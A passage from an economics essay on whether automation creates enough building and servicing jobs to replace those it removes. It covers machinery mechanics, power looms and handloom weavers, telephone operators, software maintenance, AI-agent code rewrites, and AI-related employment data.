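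Recent automation does not account for all 439,600 jobs, because the same mechanics also repair hydraulic lifts, packaging lines and other machinery that factories had long before they had robots. A mechanic who spends one day a week on a welding robot and the rest on old presses counts as one industrial machinery mechanic, and the statistics don't separate the two kinds of work. Some of the projected growth also comes from mechanics taking over tasks from less skilled machinery maintenance workers. The bureau expects the number of those workers to fall by 3%, partly because firms can now predict when a machine will need attention and schedule repairs more efficiently.

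But suppose that all industrial machinery mechanics, machinery maintenance workers and millwrights (who install and move heavy machines) did owe their jobs to automation. The three occupations had 538,300 jobs in 2024, and about half of these were in manufacturing, which employed 12.8 million people, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Producing the goods of the future* (2026). That is about one of these workers for every 48 people employed in manufacturing. The figure leaves out people who build the machines and those who repair tractors and trucks, so it undercounts the jobs that machinery supports. But it suggests that repairing production machinery is a small part of factory employment, even after two centuries of mechanisation.

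The newer projections, published in August 2026, are similar. CareerFitter's *Industrial Machinery Mechanic, Machinery Maintenance Worker, or Millwright*, a page on a careers website, quotes their figure of 17.8% employment growth between 2025 and 2035. The figure is for industrial machinery mechanics, which the page uses to represent the wider group. Over the same years, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) projects a 0.4% fall in employment in production occupations, as manufacturers install more automated machinery.

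Mechanics are therefore gaining jobs as production workers lose them, but the projections can't show whether the gains will be large enough to offset the losses. The bureau assumes full employment in 2035 and technological change at about its historical pace. It also advises readers to focus more on the direction and relative size of the changes than on the exact numbers.

### Who could take the new jobs

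Even one new job for every three lost would help displaced workers only if they could do the new work. Hunt and Hunt considered the mismatch in skills between the jobs lost and the jobs created, which they called a "skill-twist", the most remarkable result of their study. Robots would eliminate 100,000 to 200,000 traditional blue-collar jobs and create only 8,500 to 17,000 similar ones. More than half of the new jobs would require at least two years of college. The largest group would be robotics technicians, with 12,000 to 25,000 jobs, followed by engineers.

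Hunt and Hunt expected the car industry to be affected most, with robots taking over 15 to 20% of its welding jobs and 27 to 37% of its painting jobs. The maintenance work would go to experienced electricians already in the factories, who belonged to the skilled-trades section of the United Auto Workers union and needed at most three months of extra training. They would be chosen ahead of welders who had lost their jobs and college graduates with new robotics qualifications.

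Hunt and Hunt expected few layoffs, because enough people left car factories each year for employers to cut jobs without dismissing anyone. They expected the job cuts to hurt young and less educated people, who would look for factory jobs that no longer existed. They also worried that community colleges, which were eager to offer robotics courses, might train too many technicians.

Others at the time shared this concern. The General Accounting Office's *Advances In Automation Prompt Concern Over Increased U.S. Unemployment*, a staff study from the US government's audit agency, attributes some short-run unemployment to automation's effect on job requirements. Ayres and Miller (1982) wanted training programmes to move workers from obsolete skills to scarce ones. Hunt and Hunt agreed retraining might be necessary but complained that Ayres and Miller had offered no evidence about which occupations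 would grow.

The gap in skills looks narrower in today's maintenance jobs. Electro-mechanical technicians typically need a two-year degree or a vocational certificate, but industrial machinery mechanics, who outnumber them about 29 to 1, typically need only a high school diploma and a year or more of on-the-job training. Many of these mechanics also have to know how to weld. Industrial machinery mechanics earned a median of $63,760 in 2024, compared with $51,000 for welders and related workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. A welder who loses a job to a robot could therefore realistically move to a better-paid job repairing machines if a nearby factory is hiring, but there will be far fewer of these jobs than there were welders if the ratios from 1983 still hold.

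## Where jobs came from after looms and telephone exchanges were mechanised

By Hunt and Hunt's ratios, robots would create about one building or servicing job for every three jobs they removed. If older machines had similar ratios, most of the people they displaced must have found other kinds of work. Premise 2, that building and servicing jobs were a main reason employment recovered, would then be wrong.

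The power loom and the automatic telephone exchange are good test cases because both are mechanical automation, each took over most of the work of a large occupation, and historians have had time to find out what happened next.

### When cheaper cloth means more weavers

Employment in an industry depends on how much it produces and how much each worker produces:

employment = output / output per worker

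A machine that doubles output per worker halves employment unless the industry sells more. If competition makes the price fall in step with the labour needed, the price also halves. With a constant price elasticity of demand *e*, sales then rise by a factor of 2^*e*, and employment changes by a factor of 2^*e* / 2. For any rise in productivity,

employment after / employment before = (output per worker after / output per worker before)^(*e* − 1)

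Jobs therefore grow only if *e* is greater than one. The invoice clerks in the earlier example follow the same formula.

Suppose 1,000 weavers make 100,000 yards of cloth a year, and new looms double each weaver's output from 100 yards to 200. If the elasticity of demand is 1.5, sales rise to about 283,000 yards and the mills need 1,414 weavers, 41% more than before. If it is 0.5, sales rise to only about 141,000 yards and the mills need 707 weavers, 29% fewer.

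How far the price falls matters as much as the elasticity. If mill owners double productivity but cut the price by only a quarter, then with an elasticity of 1.5, sales rise by 54% and employment still falls by 23%. The owners would have to pass most of the saving on to customers to sell enough extra cloth to keep the weavers in work.

### American cotton, steel and cars

The economist James Bessen has studied two centuries of data on American manufacturing. He reports in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019) that output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold in the nineteenth century, but Americans came to use a hundred times as much cotton cloth. Dividing the second figure by the first suggests that employment more than tripled. According to Bessen's figures for weavers, relayed by the blog The Gipster (2013), machines removed 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of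 cloth, but the number of textile jobs quadrupled.

Later the same industries lost most of their jobs. In 1958 American mills weaving cotton and synthetic cloth had more than 300,000 production workers, and steelmakers had more than 500,000. By 2011 the numbers were 16,000 and 100,000. Imports caused some of these losses, especially after the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of the decline in manufacturing jobs since the 1950s to technology and changing demand.

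Employment in textiles and steel rose in the nineteenth century and fell in the late twentieth, but Bessen points out in the column *Automation and jobs* that productivity grew at similar rates in both periods. The reversal came from a change in how customers responded to lower prices, not from faster automation. In the early nineteenth century the average adult had one set of clothes, and families made much of their cloth at home. As cloth became cheaper, people bought more clothes. By the middle of the twentieth century most people had full closets and were using cloth for curtains and upholstery, so further price cuts no longer increased sales much.

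In Bessen's model, people buy a product for every use that is worth more to them than its price. Suppose a village has possible uses for 100 yards of cloth, with values spread evenly between $0 and $10 a yard. Weavers earn $10 an hour, and their wages are the only cost of making cloth.

| Yards woven per hour | Price per yard | Yards sold | Elasticity at that price | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
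| 1.25 | $8 | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | $5 | 50 | 1 | 25 |
| 5 | $2 | 80 | 0.25 | 16 |
| 10 | $1 | 90 | 0.11 | 9 |

Productivity rises in every row, but employment grows only until the price reaches $5. Above that price many uses are still too expensive, so a price cut brings in many new sales. Below it, the village already has cloth for most of its uses. Bessen proves that elasticity falls from above one to below one in this way for several common distributions of value, and estimates how far it fell in three industries:

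| Industry | Innovation that began rapid growth | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | Power loom, 1814 | 2.13 in 1810 | 0.02 in 1995 |
| Steel | Bessemer process, 1856 | 3.49 in 1860 | 0.16 in 1982 |
| Cars | Ford's assembly line, 1913 | 6.77 in 1910 | 0.15 in 2007 |

Bessen calls these estimates very rough. The model fits the history of consumption closely, but this is weak evidence for it, because many smooth curves would fit series that rise quickly and then level off. The model also leaves out substitutes and new products. The growth in mill jobs overstates the growth in work, since some new mill workers were making cloth that families had previously made for themselves without pay.

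Even so, without a large increase in sales it is hard to explain why textile employment rose for so long. Rising incomes and a growing population contributed to that increase, but Bessen considers the fall in prices more important, because between 1810 and 2011 income per person rose thirtyfold while output per hour in cotton textiles rose more than eight hundredfold.

### The British handloom weavers

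An industry can gain jobs while ruining the people whose work it mechanises. In Britain, mechanising cotton production first helped hand weavers and then destroyed their trade.

Spinning was mechanised before weaving. According to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024), spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s, 2,000 hours with the spinning mule of 1780 and only 300 hours by about 1795. Some hand spinners lost their work, but the cheap yarn increased demand for weavers, who still worked by hand at home. Weaving was easy to learn and needed little money to start. It attracted thousands of people, including many former spinners, and paid well from about 1780 to 1800.

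Automation created these weaving jobs because mechanising one stage of production increased demand for labour at the next, which was still done by hand. The jobs did not involve building or servicing machines.

Power looms then mechanised weaving. Several hundred thousand skilled weavers lost their trade to a smaller number of power-loom workers, who earned less and worked in dangerous factories. Acemoglu and Johnson report that handloom weavers' wages, adjusted for the cost of living, more than halved between 1806 and 1820. The weavers had few other ways to earn a living. They had little power to resist, because fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832 and workers had no legal right to bargain collectively.

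The power loom was probably not the only cause of the collapse in hand weavers' wages, although MIT Stone Center (2026) describes the collapse as its result. Acemoglu and Johnson date the loom's growing adoption to the 1810s, after the start of the period in which wages halved, and hand weaving was so easy to enter that the trade could have become overcrowded without any new machine. But once the looms spread, cheaper cloth could not help the hand weavers, because the extra sales went to the factories.

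The demand formula doesn't apply to people whom a machine replaces altogether, because it assumes that workers use the new machine and become more productive. When they are replaced, greater sales create work for someone else. Bessen makes the same point about complete automation but finds it rare. Of 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, only one, elevator operator, had disappeared mainly because of automation by 2010.

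### How long British wages lagged

Workers in factories and other trades also waited a long time to benefit. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker in Britain rose by 46% but the average real wage rose by only 12%, according to figures in *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009). Average real wages did not rise at all from 1800 to 1830. Allen named the 1780 to 1840 period after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in 1845. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

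Allen estimates that workers' share of national income fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to about 50% in the mid-nineteenth, then recovered by 1900. Meanwhile, the return on capital rose from about 10% a year to more than 20%. In Allen's model, new technology increased the demand for capital, and capital owners saved and invested much of their higher profits. By the middle of the nineteenth century, they had built up enough capital for wages to begin rising with productivity.

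Other historians dispute both the size of the lag and its explanation. Gregory Clark estimates that wages grew faster, and output more slowly, than in the figures Allen uses, which would mean that workers gained the most from industrialisation. Allen finds neither of Clark's series convincing. Another explanation for the lag is the combination of bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports and kept food expensive until 1846.

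In *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution* (2022), Nicholas Crafts agrees that workers' purchasing power grew more slowly than output per worker, but doubts that they received a much smaller share of income. He distinguishes what wages could buy from what employers paid in wages relative to the prices of their goods. If food prices rise faster than the price of cloth, a mill worker's wage can keep up with the value of the cloth while buying less bread. Relative to the prices of what workers produced, wages grew about as fast as productivity, and labour's share changed little. Crafts concludes that economists who want an example of rapid labour-saving technology greatly reducing labour's share "must look elsewhere".

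The gap between wage and output growth also looks smaller over an earlier period. The think tank ITIF (2020) cites Crafts's estimates that wages rose by 12% and output per worker by 16% between 1770 and 1820. Crafts (2021), in *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution*, adds that slow wage growth may even have been a good outcome given rapid population growth.

This disagreement is about workers in general, but Acemoglu and Johnson call the collapse of wages in weaving "incontrovertible". They think workers gained later partly because industry had begun to create new tasks, which became important with the railways in the 1830s. These tasks became widespread only after about 1850, when a weaver who had been 30 in 1810 would have been 70.

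### Replacing the telephone operators

In 1920 a telephone call in most American cities went through a switchboard, where an operator plugged in a wire to connect the two lines. The telephone company AT&T was the largest employer in the United States, and about half its workers were operators. Most operators were young, white, American-born women, and about 4% of employed women in that group were operators. Up to 40% of operators left each year, so many more women held the job at some point.

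Mechanical switching let callers connect themselves. Each turn of a dial sent electrical pulses that moved switches at the exchange to the right line. AT&T expected the equipment to cut the number of operators in large cities by up to 80%, though operators would still have to handle long-distance calls and enquiries.

AT&T mechanised its exchanges mainly because its network was growing. Manual switchboards became harder to run as the number of possible connections multiplied. Feigenbaum and Gross explain in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* that dial equipment was profitable only in larger markets. AT&T also had to adapt much of the rest of its business to make the equipment work. The share of its telephones with dials rose to 32% in 1930 and 60% in 1940, but the last manual exchanges survived until 1978.

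This slow, uneven change makes it possible to compare cities. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial telephones in 1924, but Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, did not get them until 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used company records and thousands of newspaper articles to date the change in each city. Their main comparison covers 2,845 cities with up to 100,000 people, of which 261 had switched by 1940. Using the censuses from 1910 to 1940, they measured how employment changed in cities after they switched and compared this with changes elsewhere, allowing for differences in city size.

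After a city switched to mechanical exchanges, the number of young women working as telephone operators fell by 50 to 80%. The drop was immediate and lasting, and it amounted to nearly 2% of all jobs held by young, white, American-born women in those cities.

Between 1920 and 1940, the number of operators in the US telephone industry rose from about 135,000 to 153,000, because the network grew and many exchanges were still manual. But the number who were young, white, American-born women fell from about 92,000 to 42,000, a loss that the national total does not show. The complex calls that remained needed experienced operators, who were usually older.

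### What happened to the operators

Feigenbaum and Gross studied what happened to the women who lost these jobs. They used family trees that amateur genealogists had put online to trace more than 27,000 operators from one census to the next, over ten years, even if the women had married and changed their names. They compared these operators with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods, and with operators in cities that still had manual exchanges.

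Operators in cities that mechanised their exchanges were about 8 percentage points less likely to be telephone-company operators ten years later. The difference looks small because most young operators would have left by then anyway. Among operators aged 26 or over, who were more likely to have made a career of the job, the share still in any paid work was about 7 points lower than it would otherwise have been. Those who kept working were about 10 points more likely to have moved into lower-paid occupations.

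The US Women's Bureau surveyed 78 telephone operators in two cities who had lost their jobs. A year later, 18 were working for the telephone company again and 33 had jobs in other industries, including ten in shops, eight in offices and seven at private switchboards. The other 27 were in neither group. Many of the women had been unemployed for a time and then had to accept lower wages.

### Where the next young women found work

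Women who reached working age after telephone exchanges were mechanised did better. Feigenbaum and Gross found no overall fall in the share of young women with jobs. Their best estimate is a rise of 0.03 percentage points, although by the usual statistical standards the data can't quite rule out a fall as large as the loss of operators' jobs.

The evidence on what jobs these women did is clearer. Among young women who were working, the share employed as telephone operators fell by 1.51 percentage points after a city switched. The share in restaurant work rose by 0.81 points, and the share working as typists, stenographers or secretaries rose by 0.52 points. Together, these two increases equal almost nine-tenths of the fall. Beauty parlours accounted for another 0.12 points.

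Some increase was inevitable, because when one occupation shrinks, the others make up a larger share of the total. Feigenbaum and Gross calculate that this effect alone would have added only about 0.06 points to restaurant work's share and 0.18 to secretarial work's, so employers must also have wanted more waitresses and secretaries, or found it easier to hire them.

Secretarial work paid about as well as operating a switchboard, but restaurant work paid less. Women aged 21 to 25 often became secretaries, while those aged 16 to 20 were more likely to work in restaurants. The typical pay of the occupations open to the younger group fell by about 2%. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that wages fell within the occupations that grew, but their wage data are too imprecise to rule out a rise or fall of 10%. They also found no sign that the young women pushed other groups out of these jobs.

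Most of the new jobs that followed the mechanisation of telephone exchanges were outside the telephone industry. Cheaper calls can't explain the recovery in employment, because AT&T usually raised its rates when it introduced dial telephones, using the cost of the equipment to justify the increase to regulators. Dialling also saved less than an hour and a half a year per business telephone. The productivity effect, in which lower prices lead people to buy more, was therefore weak.

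Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire. A doctor who wanted someone to take notes, for example, might now find a stenographer who would previously have gone to work for the telephone company. Most of the growth in secretarial work came from local industries that had not employed secretaries before. This fits the reinstatement effect, in which new tasks raise demand for labour, but the evidence is indirect because the census did not record people's tasks. Restaurants do not show this pattern and may have hired more people for the same work.

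The recovery also depended on local conditions. Young women's employment fell after the change in cities that the Great Depression had hit hardest, and the results were worse in manufacturing cities, where most employers hired men. Only about 2% of young women's jobs had disappeared, at a time when office work was expanding nationally. People in a city that lost a much larger share of its jobs might not have found new work so easily.

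### How many of the new jobs were building and servicing machines

Feigenbaum and Gross found no increase in young women's employment in other jobs at telephone companies after exchanges were mechanised. Among operators who lost their positions, additional non-operator jobs of every kind in the industry, including servicing, made up for only about one in eight of the operator jobs lost. The technicians who maintained the switches were nearly all men.

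Those technicians still count towards total employment, as do the people who built and installed the equipment. Preparing an exchange for the change usually took two or three years, and AT&T converted many cities, so there must have been a good deal of this work. Feigenbaum and Gross don't say how many people did it, so nobody can calculate what share of the lost operator jobs were replaced by jobs building and servicing the equipment.

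In American cotton, mill employment grew because mills sold more cloth. Bessen's figures cover production workers in the industry itself, so they exclude anyone who made looms in a separate machine works. Growing mills needed more people to repair looms, but they ran more looms because they were selling more cloth. The number of loom-makers and repairers is missing. Steel is harder to classify because some of it went into machinery, so the steelworkers who made it owed their jobs partly to machine-building.

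Marx quoted an 1861 census figure of about 61,000 machine-makers in England and Wales, which gives a rough upper limit on the jobs that building power looms created in Britain. If only 200,000 handloom weavers had lost their trade, a cautious reading of "several hundred thousand", all the machine-makers together would equal 30% of them. The share due to power looms must have been much smaller, because machine-makers also built other machinery. The census figure leaves out Scotland and mechanics employed inside the mills, but it also dates from decades after the weavers' wages collapsed, when machine-making had had time to grow.

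Machinery is central to Allen's explanation for the later rise in British wages. In his model, wages rise because workers have more capital to work with, not because building that capital gives them jobs.

Premise 2 is therefore wrong about employment growth in American cotton mills and about the young women who would have become telephone operators. It remains unproven for total employment, because the counts of loom-makers, switch installers and technicians are missing. In the cities Feigenbaum and Gross studied, the recovery in young women's employment depended on jobs in offices and restaurants, not on repair work.

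## How the upkeep of software differs from the upkeep of machines

Premise 3 is that software creates far fewer building and servicing jobs than machinery did. This could be true even though such jobs did little for telephone operators and American weavers. If it is, anyone who expects software to create repair work as looms and robots did will be disappointed.

### What makes software cheap to keep running

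Because a program costs almost nothing to copy, most of the building work ends when the first copy is finished. Code also doesn't wear out. A bearing fails because it has turned millions of times, but a program that has added up a million invoices will add up the next one the same way. If it gives a wrong answer, either the mistake was there from the start or something around the program has changed. Once a programmer corrects the mistake, every user can download the correction, whereas a mechanic who finds a weak part in one loom has to replace it in all the others.

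Software can also spread quickly. Mechanising the telephone exchanges gave installers work for more than half a century, but a bank's customers can download its app on the day the bank releases it. Firms may take years to adopt a program, because it is of little use until staff change how they work. But when firms adopt software quickly, displaced workers have less time to find other jobs, and there is no long period of installation work.

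### A simple model of upkeep

For machines, servicing jobs were *s* × *K*, the repairers each machine needs times the number of machines. Software needs a longer formula:

upkeep jobs = (*N* × *q* × *w*) + (*r* × *C*) + (*h* × *U*)

Here *N* is the number of distinct programs, *q* is the number of changes people ask for in each program per year, and *w* is the years of work each change takes. The other terms cover *C* computers, each needing *r* technicians, and *U* users, each needing *h* support staff. The formula has no term for the number of copies of each program.

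The following illustration compares a program with a group of robots when the use of both rises tenfold. Each robot needs 0.2 repairers, a figure from Hunt and Hunt. The program's numbers are invented: it needs 200 changes a year that take a tenth of a year each, one technician for every 250 computers, and one support worker for every 10,000 users.

| | Before | After a tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|
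| Robots | 160 | 1,600 |
| **Robot repairers** | **32** | **320** |
| Users of the program | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Computers running it | 500 | 5,000 |
| Developers | 20 | 20 |
| Computer technicians | 2 | 20 |
| Support staff | 10 | 100 |
| **All software upkeep** | **32** | **140** |

The program's upkeep rises a little more than fourfold, because the same 20 developers serve everyone. This is the strongest version of premise 3, and it does not assume that software is free of faults.

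The saving depends on everyone using the same program. If ten companies each write their own and get 100,000 users each, they need 320 people between them, as many as the robots need. New users may also want things the old ones didn't, such as tax rules for other countries. If their requests raise the number of changes from 200 a year to 1,000, the program needs 100 developers and 220 people in all. The saving also shrinks as the number of users grows. With another tenfold rise in users, upkeep would go from 140 people to 1,220, almost nine times as many, because by then nearly all the work is in support and computers.

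### Why programs keep changing

The number of changes people ask for therefore matters, and the computer scientist Meir Lehman spent decades studying it. He began with IBM's OS/360, an operating system for large computers, and eventually drew up eight "laws of software evolution". They apply to what he called E-type programs. He originally defined these as programs that "mechanise a human or societal activity", which is very close to a definition of software automation.

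*Rules and Tools for Software Evolution Planning and Management* (Lehman and Ramil, 2001) states the first law of software evolution, which is that people must continually adapt a program used in the real world or it becomes less and less satisfactory. A payroll program that was correct in December can pay employees the wrong amount in January, with no change to its code, because the government has changed the tax rates.

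Two other laws add to the work. A program grows more complex as programmers change it, which makes later changes harder unless they spend time simplifying it. Users also expect it to do more over the years. Adrian Colyer's *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution* (2020), a summary of Lehman's 1980 paper, explains that an E-type program can cause the changes it must adapt to, because it becomes part of the activity it automates. For example, employees who can see their payslips online will soon want to correct their addresses there too.

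Some programs don't need this upkeep. A routine that sorts a list of numbers only has to meet a fixed specification, so it can run unchanged for decades. Lehman called these S-type programs. But as Lehman and Ramil point out, most of the systems that businesses rely on are E-type.

One of the laws supports premise 3. According to this law, the average rate of work on a program tends to stay constant over its life. If that is right, the model is correct to assume that a program that gains users year after year doesn't gain developers at the same pace. Lehman and Ramil were still investigating the law in 2001, so it is weak evidence.

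The evidence for the other laws is thin too. Critics complained that Lehman had started from a single, untypical system and left his terms vague. One critic tested the laws statistically and found little support for some of them. Lehman's group later collected records from several other systems, including a bank's transaction system and a defence system, and found them generally consistent with six of the eight laws. But these were all large systems whose owners were still releasing new versions, the kind most likely to fit the laws. The first law is believable mainly because the reasons for it are ordinary, such as changes in tax rates, banks' file formats and customers' phones.

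### How much of the work is maintenance

Programmers often say that most of the cost of software comes after its first release. This is partly a matter of definition. Lehman counted every change after the first version as maintenance, including new features. Colyer is not surprised that maintenance, defined this way, takes far more time than the original development.

The best-known early survey, *Characteristics of Application Software Maintenance* (Lientz, Swanson and Tompkins, 1978), used a similarly broad definition. Of the 120 organisations sent a questionnaire, 69 replied. Maintenance took about half of their programming staff's time. More than half of that went on improvements, and only about a fifth on fixing errors. Lientz and his colleagues also mentioned rough estimates by others that put maintenance as high as 75 or 80% of all programming resources.

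These figures are nearly fifty years old and come from forms filled in by managers, when large organisations wrote much of their own software for their own computers. They also measure how staff divided their time in one period, not a program's cost over its lifetime.

Even an exact measure of maintenance's share of software work would not show how many jobs it provides, because the total amount of work may be small. Suppose 20 people write a program in a year and two people then maintain it for 30 years. Maintenance takes 60 of the 80 person-years, or 75%, but never employs more than two people at a time.

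### How many people work on software

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* counts 1,717,800 software developers in the US in 2025, and another 187,600 people who test software. Together they outnumber the mechanics, maintenance workers and millwrights who look after production machinery by about 3.5 to one, so premise 3 is wrong if it means that software employs hardly anybody.

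The comparison favors software because it counts the people who write programs but not the people who build machines. Many developers also work on software that automates nothing, such as games. The bureau lists maintenance among developers' duties but doesn't estimate how much of their time it takes.

Where developers work helps to explain why there are so many of them. Only about 10% work for software publishers, while 29% work for firms that design computer systems, 11% in finance and insurance, and 8% in manufacturing. Some of these other employers also sell one product to many customers, but a bank's developers mostly work on the bank's own systems. In the model's terms, *N* is large. Even if a program costs nothing to copy, that doesn't help a firm that wants one nobody else has.

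These workers are also expensive. The median developer earned $135,980 in 2025, about 2.7 times the median for all workers. The same limit applies here as to machines. A program that only does existing work more cheaply has to remove the equivalent of at least 2.7 jobs at the median wage for every developer's salary it covers, and more if the software company is to make a profit. Premise 3 is better supported here. Software can provide nearly two million jobs and still create few for each one it removes, but the bureau's figures can't give that ratio because they don't record the jobs that software removed.

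### Kodak and Instagram

A popular comparison makes premise 3 look obvious. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier wrote in *Who Owns the Future?* (2013) that Kodak employed more than 140,000 people at its height, while Instagram employed 13 when Facebook bought it for a billion dollars in 2012. Kodak had filed for bankruptcy a few months before the sale.

Kodak made film, chemicals, photographic paper and cameras, while Instagram made a program for sharing phone photos. Other companies' workers built the phones, put up the masts and ran the rented servers that stored the photos, and none of them are counted among Instagram's 13 employees. Susskind's comparison of AT&T with Apple also leaves out workers at other companies. Lanier also compared an old company at its peak with one that was less than two years old. Instagram did not ruin Kodak, since digital cameras had destroyed most of the demand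 for film before the app existed.

A fair comparison would count everyone who made, sold and developed film against everyone who makes phone cameras, runs the networks and servers, or earns a living from posting pictures. It might still support Lanier's view, because digital pictures don't need a person to process them, as every roll of film did. Instagram had about 30 million users when Facebook bought it, more than two million for each employee. That ratio is good evidence that one program needs few people, but it doesn't measure how many people photography employs.

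### AI agents that do the upkeep

In the model so far, people do the upkeep. In 2026 AI agents, programs that can carry out long tasks with little supervision, do a good deal of it. GitHub, a site where many programmers keep their code, reported in October that agents were involved in one in three proposed code changes, up from fewer than one in ten a year earlier, according to Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026).

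*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) is an unusually detailed account of one large software repair. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs. Bun was written in Zig, a language that requires programmers to manage the computer's memory themselves, and the team kept having to fix crashes and leaks caused by memory-management mistakes. The language Rust rejects many of those mistakes before the program runs. Sumner reports that Anthropic's AI model Claude translated all 535,496 lines from Zig to Rust in 11 days.

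Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy translated a file, and at least two others looked for reasons the result was wrong. Sumner watched the output and changed the instructions when the same kind of mistake kept appearing. Bun's existing automated tests included more than a million checks, and Sumner merged the new version once it passed all of them.

Sumner thinks the job would have taken three engineers about a year. Eleven days of one person's time is about 1% of that, not counting the checking and repairs that came afterwards. The saving in money was much smaller. The AI cost about $165,000 at list prices, while three developers on the median US salary would cost about $408,000. Much of the money that would have gone to wages went to computing instead.

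Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used a version of the model that the public could not yet buy. But GitHub had a similar experience. Its engineers moved the software behind Copilot, its AI coding assistant, to more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that Stephen Toub, the engineer who did most of the work, said it took around $120,000 and three weeks of his own time, with support from a team. He estimated that a team would once have needed a year or two. *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (InfoQ, 2026) adds that people reviewed the code, which was added in 128 separate changes. GitHub sells Copilot, so it also has an interest in presenting the project as a success.

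Neither rewrite took work away from anyone directly. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes a project of this size as unaffordable before agents. Without agents, Sumner's team would have kept fixing the bugs one at a time rather than spend a year on a rewrite. The rewrite should make some of that bug-fixing unnecessary, so it may still reduce the amount of work for people.

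Rewrites are also an easy case for AI, because the old program serves as a complete specification of the new one and tests can check the result. Engineer's Codex warns that agents still miss undocumented behaviour in the old program. Even with a million checks, the new Bun had 19 known faults that the old one did not, all since fixed. In one, Claude had left a temporary number in place, which cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that real projects hit. The changes Lehman had in mind are harder to check, because someone first has to decide what the program should do about a new law or an unhappy customer. Even for routine repairs to Bun, where an automatic tester looks for bugs around the clock and Claude writes the fixes, a person still reviews and approves each one.

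In the model, agents lower *w*, the work each change takes. That reduces upkeep jobs only if *q* and *N* stay the same, and there are signs that they don't. Engineer's Codex argues that many small improvements that were never worth a week of an engineer's time become worth doing when an engineer can handle ten or twenty of them in that week. Shopify, which makes software for online shops, has decided to replace the shared code behind its mobile apps with separate versions for iPhones and Android phones, so it will have two sets of code to maintain instead of one. As with cotton cloth, the effect on jobs depends on whether demand grows faster than the work per unit falls.

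### What has happened to developers' jobs

The number of developers had not fallen by 2025, as we would expect if agents were replacing them faster than demand for software grew. Lemire (2026), in *The data does not show mass unemployment*, finds that developers made up a larger share of the US population in 2025 than in 2021, and that their average pay rose slightly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 10% more developers and testers by 2035, compared with 3% more jobs overall, although a projection made during such rapid change may be unreliable.

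Hiring figures are harder to interpret. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, reports that US advertisements for software developers rose by almost 15% after Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, while advertisements for all jobs fell by 7%. It cautions that the timing doesn't prove a connection. Developer advertisements were also still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level.

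*State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) finds a much weaker recovery. Openings for engineers at technology companies grew by 15% in 2025 but by only 2.5% in the year to November 2026. American companies hired about 113,000 software engineers between May 2025 and April 2026, less than half the number at the 2022 peak, and hiring has fallen every year since that peak.

Hiring can halve without employment falling if developers change jobs less often. Rising job advertisements and falling hires can also mean that firms can't find the people they want. Rachitsky interprets the figures this way, and Indeed's data are consistent with that, since senior posts accounted for 71% of the growth in developer advertisements in the year to May 2026. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) found that 69.3% of software development advertisements in early 2026 were for senior people, compared with about 14% across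 all occupations.

Tech Times UK, citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that employment of developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% from its 2024 level. Haldar, a software blogger, traces the concern about junior developers to research by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found a decline in employment among junior software engineers from about late 2022 but no comparable decline among mid-career and senior engineers.

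The fall began more than two years before Claude Code came out, so coding agents can't have started it. They may have prolonged it, if firms now give agents the small fixes that beginners used to do. But technology companies also hired far too many people during the pandemic and then cut back, and when firms stop hiring, people who don't yet have a job suffer first.

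## The construction, technical and supervisory jobs AI has created so far

Software developers do only part of the work that AI creates, because language models also need chips, buildings and power. The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse is postponed. An AI jobs boom is here* (September 2026) estimates that AI has created about one million American jobs across software and this infrastructure.

The million jobs fall into two groups. Since 2023, five industries involved in building and equipping data centres, from electrical contracting to equipment manufacturing, have gained about 320,000 more jobs than if they had grown in line with construction and manufacturing generally. Since 2022, the professions closest to AI, such as engineering, software development, mathematics and data science, have gained about 730,000 more than if they had grown in line with professional employment as a whole.

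The Economist compares these gains with about 200,000 layoffs attributed to AI since mid-2023. It also reports that since January 2023 employment has fallen by about 10% among customer-service workers and about 15% among secretaries and administrative assistants. Much of that fall may not appear in the layoff figures, because an employer can shrink a department by not replacing people who leave. In an occupation with two million workers, a 10% fall would be 200,000 jobs, as many as all the layoffs attributed to AI. AI may not be the only cause of these declines, since firms had been cutting secretaries for decades before ChatGPT, and it may not be the only cause of the million new jobs either.

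### What growth above trend measures

The number of jobs above trend is

jobs now − jobs at the start × (1 + growth rate of the comparison group)

Suppose a country has 1,000 professionals, 200 of them in occupations close to AI. Over three years, the number of professionals grows by 5%, to 1,050. The occupations close to AI grow by 15%, from 200 to 230, and the others by 2.5%, from 800 to 820. If both groups had grown by 5%, the first would have reached 210 and the second 840, so the first is 20 jobs above trend and the second is 20 below. When the trend is the growth of professional employment as a whole, the gains above trend in some professions always equal the shortfalls in the rest.

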